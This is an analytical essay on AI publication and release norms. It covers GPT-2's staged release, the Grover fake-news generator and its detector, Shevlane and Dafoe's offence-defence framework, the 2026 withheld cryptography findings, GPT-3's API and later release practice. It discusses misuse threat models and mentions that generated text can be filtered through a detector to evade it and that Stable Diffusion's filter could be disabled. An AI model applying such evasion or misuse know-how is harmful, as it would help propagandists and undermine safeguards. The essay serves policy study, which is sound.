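OpenAI also borrowed from computer security when it called staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure means warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides relied too readily on the analogy with computer security.

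### Grover, a fake-news generator meant for defence

Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington made the most developed case for openness. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) introduced Grover, a model they built to write fake news. Given a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", Grover could write the rest of the article, and readers found its disinformation more trustworthy than disinformation written by people.

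The team then tested how well software could tell Grover's articles from real news. With a moderate amount of training data, the best existing detectors were right 73% of the time, compared with 92% for a version of Grover adapted for the task. The researchers concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself, and that this showed the importance of releasing strong generators publicly.

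If the best detector is a modified generator, a laboratory that withholds the generator also withholds the detector. Zellers gave further reasons for release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought the immediate danger was small, because software could still easily detect Grover's articles and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep them on message. Grover was also easy to replicate, since its largest model had cost only 35,000 dollars to train. He argued that a serious adversary would probably train a bigger model, so defenders needed to study strong models first.

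At first, the team released the code and the smaller models but gave the weights of the largest only to research groups that applied, more than 30 of them by the time Zellers wrote. He said OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired this approach. The team made the largest model public several months later. Zellers disliked having to vet applicants under rules that his group had written alone, and suggested that reviewers in the field might vote on whether to release a model's weights.

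Grover's developers therefore disagreed with OpenAI less than it seemed. Both groups delayed releasing their largest model and gave selected researchers early access. They differed mainly on how many researchers should get that access, and OpenAI had chosen four outside partners.

OpenAI replied to the argument from defence by saying that releasing a model also enables misuse. In May 2019 it had tried to support defence without enabling misuse by publishing text samples from all four sizes of GPT-2, so that researchers could train a detector on the largest model's writing without having the model. The samples helped only in part, because a real adversary can fine-tune a model or change how it picks words, and researchers need the weights to study those changes. Zellers thought that any compromise, such as an interface for limited experiments, would either fail to stop misuse or hamper research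 into defences.

The 92% figure also supports publication less than it seems to. As with OpenAI's detector, most alarms would be false on a website where only a tiny share of the articles is synthetic. A propagandist can also run articles through a public detector and keep only those that get past it. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a later finding by the Grover team that Grover articles filtered this way were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

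The defence was also limited to news. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) cites work by Adelani and colleagues, who used GPT-2 to generate fake product reviews and found that neither Grover nor GPT-2 could detect them accurately. Grover gave researchers a strong model to practise on, but its ability to write articles to order worked as intended and the defence it made possible was unreliable.

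Zellers's point about human labour also weakened quickly. In February 2019, people objected that GPT-2 was too hard to direct to be useful for propaganda. Grover and CTRL, both published within the year, let users steer the text with details such as a title. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude from this that researchers should judge a line of research by the models likely to follow from it, not by the current model's flaws.

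### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to replace the borrowed analogy with questions whose answers can differ from field to field. They took the term "offence-defence balance" from international relations, where it describes how easy attacking is compared with defending, and used it to ask whether publishing a research finding helps attackers or defenders more.

By design, the framework excludes the non-security benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and economic growth. A finding that makes misuse somewhat more likely could still be worth publishing if it helps cure a disease, so the framework cannot settle a release decision alone.

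Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have the knowledge anyway. They might discover it themselves, depending on their skill and resources, or get it from other attackers. The same is true of defenders. A large social media company employs many AI researchers and may well work out an attack before anyone publishes it, in which case it learns nothing from the publication. A warning has little value if the danger is obvious, and is more useful in a field with many hidden weaknesses, where defenders wouldn't know which one to look at.

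To use published research, attackers also have to notice it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useful only with a large investment. Knowledge meant for defence can sometimes help an attack, as the design of Grover's detector could. The reverse isn't always true, and Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, whose blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

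Publication can help defenders only if a defence is possible. Some weaknesses are part of how a system works and can't be removed with a small change. Similarly, knowing more about how to make a dangerous virus does not guarantee protection from it. Researchers have not produced a vaccine for HIV despite decades of work. The benefit of publication also depends on how many more people would look for a solution after reading it.

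Even a perfect defence is of little use if it doesn't reach the people who need it. A website's owner can repair the site for all its users at once, but locks have to be replaced building by building. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the building's whole lock system and give up the convenience of a master key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

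Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles the lock problem because it exploits social habits. In one early case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which no update can remove. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

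That conclusion depends on the kind of misuse. Publishing research on an AI system that finds security flaws in software might favour defenders more than publishing a voice imitator would, because the flaw-finder threatens digital systems, which are the easiest to repair on a large scale. The framework also does not measure its factors in a common unit. It can show that two cases differ and why, but people who disagree about how hard a defence would be will still disagree about the result.

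### The attackers who gain most

Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it alone.

Suppose a laboratory is thinking of publishing the code for a new kind of attack, and three groups might want it.

| Group | Could do it without the publication | Could do it with the publication | Gain |
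|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0% | 5% | 5 points |
| Competent programmers | 10% | 70% | 60 points |
| State agency | 95% | 100% | 5 points |

The state agency is the most dangerous of the three, but publication hardly changes what it can do. The novices don't gain much either, because most could not run the code. Nearly all the added risk comes from the programmers. An analyst who considers only the most capable adversary would wrongly conclude that publication makes no difference. Zellers came close to this mistake when he argued that a serious adversary could pay for a model bigger than Grover. He was probably right, but many less serious adversaries could not afford one.

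Which attackers fall in the middle band also depends on what a laboratory chooses to publish. A paper with a deep new insight helps highly skilled groups that were already close to it. Code helps people who understand the method but would struggle to implement it. Weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. If the publication is a tool that anyone can run, the band extends down to novices. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, it extends up to nearly everyone except those scientists.

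### Should "someone else will publish it" count?

Researchers often defend a risky publication by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that similar work is already available. When Shevlane and Dafoe consider what attackers would know without the publication, they count what attackers would discover themselves but not what other researchers would publish. They want a researcher to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

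Suppose five laboratories can each build a risky model within the same month. Each one reasons that its own restraint would delay attackers by a few weeks at most, so all five publish. If all five had waited a year, defenders would have had that year to prepare. Each laboratory was right about the effect of its own choice, but together they produced a result that none of them may have wanted. Publishing a model on the grounds that attackers will soon have one anyway can also make that prediction true, as partly happened with the Brown copy.

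The case against the exclusion is that it can make a decision worse. If four of the five laboratories have already published, the fifth protects nobody by withholding its model and deprives people of whatever good the model would do. The rule also depends on members of the field influencing one another. A laboratory can hope to set an example for its peers, but probably not for a foreign competitor or a government that never intended to follow the norm.

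Shevlane and Dafoe's rule is most convincing when the other publication is only predicted and the group expected to publish could be persuaded to wait, as in Leahy's situation in June 2019. The rule is much less convincing when comparable work is already public. Refusing to count that work might help sustain a norm of restraint, but it misrepresents what attackers can already do. Developers who judge a release by its marginal risk therefore reject this part of the rule.

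### A software flaw with a quick patch

A flaw in a popular web browser might let a malicious page read a visitor's passwords. Attackers could well find it themselves, because software flaws keep turning up and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. With working attack code, even a beginner could use it. Both facts make the flaw dangerous, but they aren't enough to decide whether the finder should publish.

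Someone who finds a weakness in a browser should warn its maker privately and publish after a patch is out, because the defence is easy to spread. The maker can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the weakness completely, and most users' browsers install it automatically. After that, the published details help other programmers avoid the same mistake, and an attacker who reads them can reach only users who have not updated.

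The answer changes if the same flaw is in the control software of ten thousand water pumps that an engineer has to visit one at a time. The flaw would be just as easy to exploit and to repair, but a month's delay would no longer protect most of the people at risk.

### GPT-2's weights

No comparable patch existed for GPT-2. Detectors made too many errors to be used alone, and the other defence was for readers to become more suspicious of all text. Shevlane and Dafoe note that this suspicion burdens readers and can make them distrust true information too. The February announcement had already warned people about fake text, so publishing the weights would have added little to that warning. Publication would have helped researchers who wanted to study the model closely, but large companies could train their own.

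The defensive case for early publication was therefore weak. The case for delay depended on what attackers would have had anyway, which is the deciding factor for GPT-2. In February 2019 a state could have trained such a model cheaply, and a casual troll couldn't have done much with the weights. Withholding them kept a capability for some months from attackers between these two, such as a spammer who could program but did not have tens of thousands of dollars for computing.

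By November the spammer could download comparable models from other groups, so OpenAI's delay no longer protected much. If one applies Shevlane and Dafoe's exclusion strictly, those models don't count, and publishing in November looks almost as bad for security as it did in February. That seems wrong, because OpenAI had good reason to count models that were already public. Leahy also had good reason not to add another in June.

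The potential harm was modest in both months because GPT-2 wrote poorly about most subjects. Shevlane and Dafoe treat the size of the harm as a multiplier on the effect of publication, whether good or bad. The multiplier was small for GPT-2, which helps explain why neither side clearly won the 2019 dispute.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The multiplier is very large for a discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced jointly on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company independently discovered that part of the cryptography securing the internet is weaker than people had believed. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies reported them to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They have not named the affected algorithms and are not publishing their methods or exactly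 when they made the discoveries.

Such cryptography lets two computers exchange secrets over an open line. Its security depends on a mathematical problem that nobody can solve in a useful amount of time, so a faster method weakens every system that relies on that problem. "Post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, are already an effective defence because they use different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses.

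The difficulty of spreading that defence decides the case. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, has told operators of national security systems to list where they use vulnerable algorithms and to deal separately with equipment they cannot patch. An executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the deadline for federal agencies to finish the change from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027. If the two companies published a working method now, attackers could use it for years against organisations that had not yet changed.

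In the same week, on 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the leading post-quantum standards. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, explains that the attack it describes would require an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten systems in use. Attackers cannot apply it, but cryptographers can use it to choose safer designs. The details of each finding therefore gave Anthropic good security reasons to publish this one and withhold another.

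Secrecy also harms defenders. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the lack of solid information has led to panic, and that a rushed change will cost more and disrupt more systems than a planned one. Owners of computer systems have had to rely on hints. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company, said the company had been briefed and advised people to assume that the two main families of algorithms, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, are affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one widely used elliptic curve was broken.

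The companies could have named the algorithms and withheld only the methods. Administrators would then know which systems to change first. The objection is that a rival laboratory with a strong mathematical model would also know where to point it, and might need little else. For this kind of announcement, the middle band consists of a few very capable organisations and no ordinary criminals. Rumours already let these organisations make a good guess at the names, so withholding the names probably protects less than withholding the methods.

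How long the secrecy will help depends on what attackers can discover themselves. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months, which suggests that others could too. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applies to this kind of mathematics, a Chinese laboratory could make the same discoveries by early March 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI finish changing even their own systems. General estimates may not hold for one specialised task, though. Withholding the methods also still keeps them from the much larger number of attackers who have no such model.

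The NSA apparently wants to go further than withholding results. According to the Reuters story, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, and the agency is considering security clearances for such work and getting a first look at significant findings. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research.

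Their objection to the pause is stronger than the objection to secrecy about methods. A company that finds a weakness can keep the method private and still warn defenders to change their systems, but if it stops looking, it cannot warn anyone, while its foreign competitors carry on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds and who sees the results.

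Shevlane and Dafoe's division between attackers and defenders is also hard to apply to the NSA, which both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, it had a reason to keep them secret that was unrelated to giving defenders time.

Anthropic and OpenAI have not said when they might publish their methods. The natural time would be after the most important systems have changed, as with a patched browser, but the comparison is inexact because new encryption standards protect only future messages. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Anyone who recorded a conversation under the old standards can keep the copy until a method becomes available, so publication will be harmful for some old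 secrets as long as they matter.

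## Release practice after GPT-2, from the GPT-3 interface to published norms

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020, six months after publishing the last of the GPT-2 models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. This time OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the model. Over the next few years, other large developers also withheld the weights of many of their strongest models.

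Companies had other reasons to withhold larger and more valuable models, so GPT-2's coming first does not show that it caused this change. The best evidence of its influence is how people explained their decisions at the time, and there is some from 2019. According to Lawfare, the start-up AI21 Labs released a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator on the grounds that the public versions of Grover and GPT-2 were equally large. Grover's developers and Connor Leahy also referred to OpenAI when they explained their restraint. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, a commentary from a Georgetown University research centre, credits GPT-2 with starting that year's debate but notes that the field did not agree on firm norms in 2019.

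### GPT-3's misuse analysis

OpenAI's analysis of GPT-3 was more thorough than the two short lists it had published with GPT-2. It covered possible misuses, threat actors, and the incentives that might lead them to use a language model.

In 2019, OpenAI was concerned that language models could be misused for fake news, spam and phishing. With GPT-3, it added fraudulent academic essays, abuse of legal and government processes, and pretexting, in which a fraudster invents a story to win someone's trust. All of these depend on people who can write well enough, so a good language model could make them easier. Readers struggled to distinguish GPT-3's short news articles from those written by people, which OpenAI called "a concerning milestone".

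OpenAI had kept watching forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and computer fraud. Since discussion of GPT-2 surged in spring 2019, it had found fewer experiments and no successful use. State-backed groups rarely plan in public, so OpenAI asked professional threat analysts about them. The analysts had noticed no change in the operations that might benefit from language models. They thought the models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that they were much better than existing ways of producing text, and it was still hard to control the content of their output. The analysts' assessment was better evidence about state-backed groups than a forum search, although analysts can also miss a well-hidden operation.

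In its discussion of incentives, OpenAI explained why a fluent model may still be of limited use to a propagandist. It imagined a bot that writes coherent posts 99% of the time. If the bot produces 10,000 posts, about 100 will be nonsense, and someone has to check all 10,000 to find them. That labour limits the size of the operation. OpenAI expected researchers to eventually make models consistent and controllable enough to interest malicious actors, but did not say when.

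OpenAI wrote much less about benefits than about misuses. It listed a few benefits, such as code completion, grammar help and better search results, but did not weigh them against the misuses. The analysis also gave no strong immediate reason to withhold GPT-3, since OpenAI had found no successful misuse and no sign of interest from states. OpenAI defended the restriction on other grounds.

### Why OpenAI sold access and kept the weights

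In June 2020 OpenAI launched an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software can send text to a model on OpenAI's servers and get a continuation back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing this over publishing the model. First, "commercializing the technology helps us pay for our ongoing AI research", as well as for work on safety and policy. Second, the models were so expensive to run that few organisations except larger companies could have used the weights. Third, OpenAI found it hard to predict what people would do with its models and could not withdraw a published model that turned out to have harmful uses, so "it feels inherently safer to release them via an API" and widen access over time.

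OpenAI also contrasted the API with GPT-2, whose misuse it could do little to prevent after publishing the weights. This comparison is direct evidence that GPT-2 shaped the company's thinking, or at least its public explanation.

The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) remarked that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology to businesses. In September, Microsoft, which had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI a year earlier, licensed GPT-3 for use in its own products (OpenAI, 2020).

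The API seems to have begun as an internal research tool, before either motive arose. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* quotes an employee who recalled that it started in about January 2020 for OpenAI's own researchers, who learned more about a model when more colleagues could try it. Staff then realised it might be good enough to sell. The employee mentioned the Microsoft agreement as "a slight incentive to try and make some money".

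The two motives conflicted over publicity. The same employee said that OpenAI had delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and deliberately made it long and dull, out of concern about artificial general intelligence (AI with a person's wide range of abilities). But OpenAI also needed customers for its product, and the commercial launch undid much of the effort to avoid attention. In July, early users posted demonstrations of GPT-3 writing working software, and Shevlane counted a rise in tweets about GPT-3 from almost none to about 900 every three hours.

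OpenAI accepted limits on its sales of access to GPT-3. It started with a private trial and reviewed each application before launch, asking who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It promised to cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam or radicalisation. It was especially wary of products that would let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject. A company that cared only about revenue might have been less strict, although it too would have wanted to avoid a scandal.

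On balance, the commercial explanation and the misuse explanation are both true, but it is hard to say how much each mattered, because charging for a model and preventing its misuse both require controlling access to it. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) repeated the reasons about money and misuse but left out the one about the models' size.

The wish to be less open also predated GPT-2. In a 2016 email quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". The interface was not a new idea either. Brundage and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that access through a central provider be studied, and other companies already sold AI services this way. GPT-2 mainly gave OpenAI practical experience of how little it could do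 once the weights were public.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a general approach that lets people use a model without getting the information they would need to rebuild or alter it, with GPT-3 as an early example. A developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them.

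Shevlane calls GPT-2's staged release "selective disclosure", because OpenAI could choose only which files to share and when. This approach works badly for a dual-use tool because users need a certain set of files to run it at all, and once they have those files they can use it for any purpose. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text, but users could find substitutes for that code online.

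Limiting model size was a crude way to control misuse of GPT-2, because the smaller models were worse at everything, including writing fake news. With an API, OpenAI could offer one strong model and distinguish between uses. It generally allowed customers to extract keywords from a passage, banned spam, and judged uses such as writing social media posts case by case.

After release, an API also lets the developer monitor what customers send to the model, revoke their access, and change the rules when it learns about a new misuse. In 2024, for example, OpenAI and Microsoft detected state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations, which OpenAI could not have done if the hackers had been running their own copies of the models.

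Outside researchers lose some freedom under this arrangement because they cannot inspect the weights. Shevlane suggests ways to restore some of it, though in 2022 these were mostly proposals. A developer could let approved researchers fine-tune a model under supervision, or run the researchers' analysis software on the model and send them the results. For universities that cannot afford to run an API, a shared platform could host models and control who gets access to what.

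Structured access also gives the developer a great deal of power, because it can loosen its rules as easily as tighten them. OpenAI's guidance in 2021 discouraged customers from building open-ended chatbots with GPT-3, though OpenAI would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. In late 2022 the company released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public. It may have learned enough by then to justify the change, but outsiders had no say in it.

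Shevlane replies that publishing a model does not share out this power either, because each user becomes free to use the model as they like but gains no say in how others use it. Widely available tools can also favour people who are already powerful. An employer, for instance, can use AI to monitor staff far more easily than staff can use it to monitor their employer. Shevlane's remedy is for governments or independent bodies to set the rules of access. This is a good answer to the claim that open models automatically spread power, but it is a weaker defence of structured access because it relies on outside oversight that OpenAI's customers did not have in 2020.

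The approach also fails if people can download an equally good model elsewhere. GPT-3 was better protected against this than GPT-2 because it was more expensive to copy. By the estimates in Shevlane's thesis, training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations, about 124 times the 2.5 × 10²¹ needed for GPT-2. If copying GPT-2 cost $25,000 to $50,000, copying GPT-3 at the same price per operation would have cost about $3 million to $6 million. Comparable copies of GPT-2 appeared within four to seven months of its announcement, but in February 2022, 21 months after the GPT-3 paper, nobody had published an open model comparable to GPT-3. The cost of computing had restrained copying for longer than OpenAI's appeals to other researchers did in 2019.

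### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, academics and civil-society groups, tried to turn the debate into common practice. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) lists GPT-2's staged release and the impact statements that a large conference had begun to require among the recent trials behind its work, and makes six recommendations.

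- Individual researchers should report a paper's contribution and motivation, its possible consequences and the computing power it used. They should also make discussion of consequences a normal part of their work.
- Research leaders should review possible consequences early, while a team can still change its plans, and commend people who identify risks.
- Conferences and journals should judge how seriously a paper deals with its consequences. A separate panel with wider expertise should decide whether a paper is too risky to publish in full.

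Reporting the computing power used helps an analyst estimate which threat actors could afford to copy the work. Partnership on AI also wanted researchers to focus on what their own paper adds to existing capabilities, which is close to an analysis of marginal risk. It recommended two separate reviews at conferences because judging a paper's consequences takes different expertise from judging its rigour. It also warned reviewers not to rely only on the risks authors name, since authors might then hide serious ones for fear of rejection.

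Partnership on AI's web guide, *Publication Norms*, deals more directly with release. The organisation asks researchers to imagine that a year from now they regret publishing, and to explain why. It then asks them to imagine that they regret not publishing. The second exercise is a useful check on an analysis that lists only harms.

The guide also gives several options for timing. Researchers can wait until a safeguard is ready, publish in stages, announce a fixed date in advance, or wait for an event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. Shevlane and Dafoe, who also favoured caution, would object to that last option because they don't want researchers to treat a rival's expected publication as a reason for their own.

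Partnership on AI warned that a company might present an overly restrictive policy as responsible publication when it wanted to protect its intellectual property. Its recommendations, which are voluntary and deal mainly with research papers, offer little help in detecting this. Partnership on AI acknowledged that AI developers lacked established guidelines for deploying products safely, but it left that problem for later work. This was a large omission by 2021, since OpenAI was already selling its best-known model as a product.

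Researchers were also divided about their duties. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, used GPT-2 as a prime example of the dispute over publication. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to support reviewing the ethics of research before publication. In a separate survey of natural language processing researchers, about half thought developers should bear ethical responsibility for later misuse of a system they had released.

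### Solaiman's six levels of release

That second figure comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which replaces the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels of access, based on releases between 2018 and 2022. Solaiman had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and by then worked at Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
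| Fully closed | At most an announcement and selected samples | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access that grows in planned steps | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or chat window for trying the model | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
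| Fully open | Every component, including the training data | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BLOOM |

Outsiders can audit and study a more open system more thoroughly, but its developer has less control over misuse. When systems are closed, a few rich companies decide how the technology develops and whose values it reflects. Solaiman does not recommend one level of openness for every system.

The scale is useful for describing releases, but its levels are not all of the same kind. Staged release is a process of moving along the scale, as GPT-2 did until anyone could download it. A developer can also offer the same kind of access only to approved people or to everyone, so two downloadable models can carry different risks. Solaiman treats who gets access as a separate choice and warns that restricting downloads to approved researchers is unreliable because they can pass on the files.

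Solaiman's chart of systems by their original method of release shows that openness was the trend until GPT-2, after which limited or closed access became more common. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed near the open end, while large companies tended to close their more powerful ones. This pattern is consistent with growing caution about misuse, but it cannot show that GPT-2 caused the change. Larger models were riskier, more expensive to build and more valuable to sell, and any of these reasons for restricting access would have produced much the same pattern.

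### Stable Diffusion, BLOOM and LLaMA

Some developers instead published their models, often because they considered openness part of their purpose. EleutherAI, a decentralised group of researchers, released its language models together with their training data. Connor Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, contributed to the group's 20-billion-parameter model of 2022. GPT-3 had by then made a model of that size less remarkable, so this was not necessarily a reversal.

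BigScience, a project of more than 1,000 researchers, built the multilingual language model BLOOM in the open. Over 30 working groups worked on topics ranging from the training data to the carbon footprint. Supporters of such projects argue that openness lets many more people study and shape a technology that a few companies would otherwise control.

BigScience also tried to limit misuse without restricting downloads. It published BLOOM under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which forbids certain uses and lets the owner take legal action against anyone who breaks its terms. But Solaiman points out that an owner cannot fully monitor what people do with a downloaded model, and that enforcement takes time and money. An anonymous swindler has little reason to obey the licence, though it may restrain a company that has lawyers and a reputation.

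Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in 2022, had a similar licence. Stability AI first tried to stage the release by letting people use the model on a server before publishing the weights, but someone leaked the weights after 12 days, which ended the study period early. The model's filter mainly blocked sexual images and let through violent ones, and anyone with the weights could disable it.

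Large companies also published some model weights. In 2022, Meta made OPT-175B, which had as many parameters as GPT-3, available for download, and it later released its LLaMA language models openly. Commercial interest can favour openness as well as secrecy. OpenAI, a competitor of Meta, listed brand, recruitment and the free work of outside developers among companies' reasons for choosing open weights.

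On 1 October 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the board in an email that OpenAI would like to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, preferably before Stability AI or someone else did. Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Altman thought publishing the model would discourage others from releasing similar ones, and wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Discouraging such releases could be a safety aim, but making it harder for rivals to raise money is a commercial one. OpenAI published no language model of this kind until gpt-oss in 2025.

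### What became of staged release

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says that staged release "didn't catch on" and that developers stopped withholding models and instead tested them, added safeguards and then released them. This view has good support. No later developer in Solaiman's discussion copied OpenAI's method of publishing weights from the smallest model to the largest. In January 2023, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* still described release norms as "in flux" and listed staged release among those that developers could adopt.

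Testing before launch also corrected a weakness of the GPT-2 decision, which was that OpenAI did not say in 2019 what finding would have made it wait. Its Preparedness Framework, as OpenAI described it in 2024, rated models from low to critical risk in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. OpenAI committed not to deploy a model rated high unless safeguards reduced the risk to medium. OpenAI did the rating itself, but outsiders could at least compare a release with that rule. The framework covered only catastrophic risks, so it would not have settled questions about spam or fake reviews.

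The other view is that parts of staged release survived in new forms, and OpenAI's practice supports it. GPT-3 began with a private trial. OpenAI first offered DALL·E 2, an image generator, only on its website, and gave developers an API seven months later. Partner research also continued. The first academic partners for GPT-3 included the Middlebury Institute, which had studied extremist uses of GPT-2, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, where researchers had built Grover. Tens of thousands applied to this programme, but OpenAI admitted very few at first, so outside research remained as narrow as it had been in 2019.

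System cards are weaker evidence of GPT-2's influence. OpenAI published one for DALL·E 2, but the format combines two older kinds of document, one describing a dataset and the other, called a model card, describing a model. Researchers proposed model cards in 2018, before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

The second view is more convincing for OpenAI than for the industry as a whole. Shevlane calls the API a natural progression from staged release, because in both cases a laboratory uses its temporary lead to control how a technology spreads. But Google and DeepMind often gave outsiders no access, which commercial secrecy could explain without any influence from GPT-2.

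Each stage of the GPT-2 release gave everyone a stronger model, and OpenAI could not reverse any of them. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept control of the model and gave more people access to it in stages. This made mistakes easier to correct, but it also meant that OpenAI never had to publish the weights. Solaiman and colleagues had described the gaps between the GPT-2 releases as time for analysing risks and benefits and for the public to adapt. A limited preview has no such agreed purpose or length, and a company can use one to study misuse, find faults in a product or manage demand.

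## Impact statements and checklists in research papers

OpenAI's misuse analysis of GPT-3 appeared in the "broader impact" section of a paper at the 2020 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the world's largest AI conferences. NeurIPS required such a section in every paper that year. Thousands of researchers had to attempt this kind of analysis, which OpenAI had given to specialists, and many had no training in it.

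### From a statement to a checklist

The NeurIPS rule resembled a proposal made two years earlier in *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht et al., 2018) that peer review should cover the negative effects of computing. Hecht and colleagues expected this to encourage research and policy that would reduce those effects. NeurIPS told authors to discuss both positive and negative consequences for society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst et al., 2021) quotes the organisers' wish that researchers consider "potential nefarious uses" as well as beneficial ones. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the section did not apply.

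The consequences of writing a poor impact statement were unclear. NeurIPS told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, think this conflict was likely to cause confusion.

Few papers faced any consequences. Reviewers could flag ethical concerns, and NeurIPS sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. NeurIPS received more than 9,400 full submissions, according to *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), and sent 13 to the advisers. It rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic datasets.

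Beygelzimer and colleagues, who chaired the 2021 programme, dropped the separate section after one year. They had found that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. Authors instead filled in a checklist that also covered reproducibility and research ethics. One item was whether they had discussed potential negative impacts on society, with examples including malicious uses such as disinformation and surveillance. Authors could answer "no" without risking rejection for it, and the chairs told reviewers to reward candour.

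The chairs also changed the page limit. The 2020 impact statement had not counted towards it, but from 2021 any discussion of impacts did. NeurIPS raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room for this discussion, though authors could use the extra page for other content, such as another experiment.

NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist but no section on broader impacts, and it rejects papers without the checklist before review. Authors should consider negative impacts and may discuss them anywhere in the paper, which gives them more freedom over what they write than in 2020. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, developers of models with a high risk of misuse should release them with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. The conference has also set out its sanctions more clearly than in 2020. Ethics reviewers can only comment, but the programme chairs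 can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, and NeurIPS can revoke a publication that violates the code.

Other venues have adopted similar rules. In 2024, ICML, another large machine-learning conference, had authors consider harm "through intended use or misuse". ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for language-processing conferences, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one.

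### What authors wrote in 2020

The abandoned statements are still the best record of how researchers approach the task. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected them from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, with a median of 138. In 185 papers, about 10%, the authors effectively opted out. A quarter of authors working on theory did so, compared with only 2% of those working on applications.

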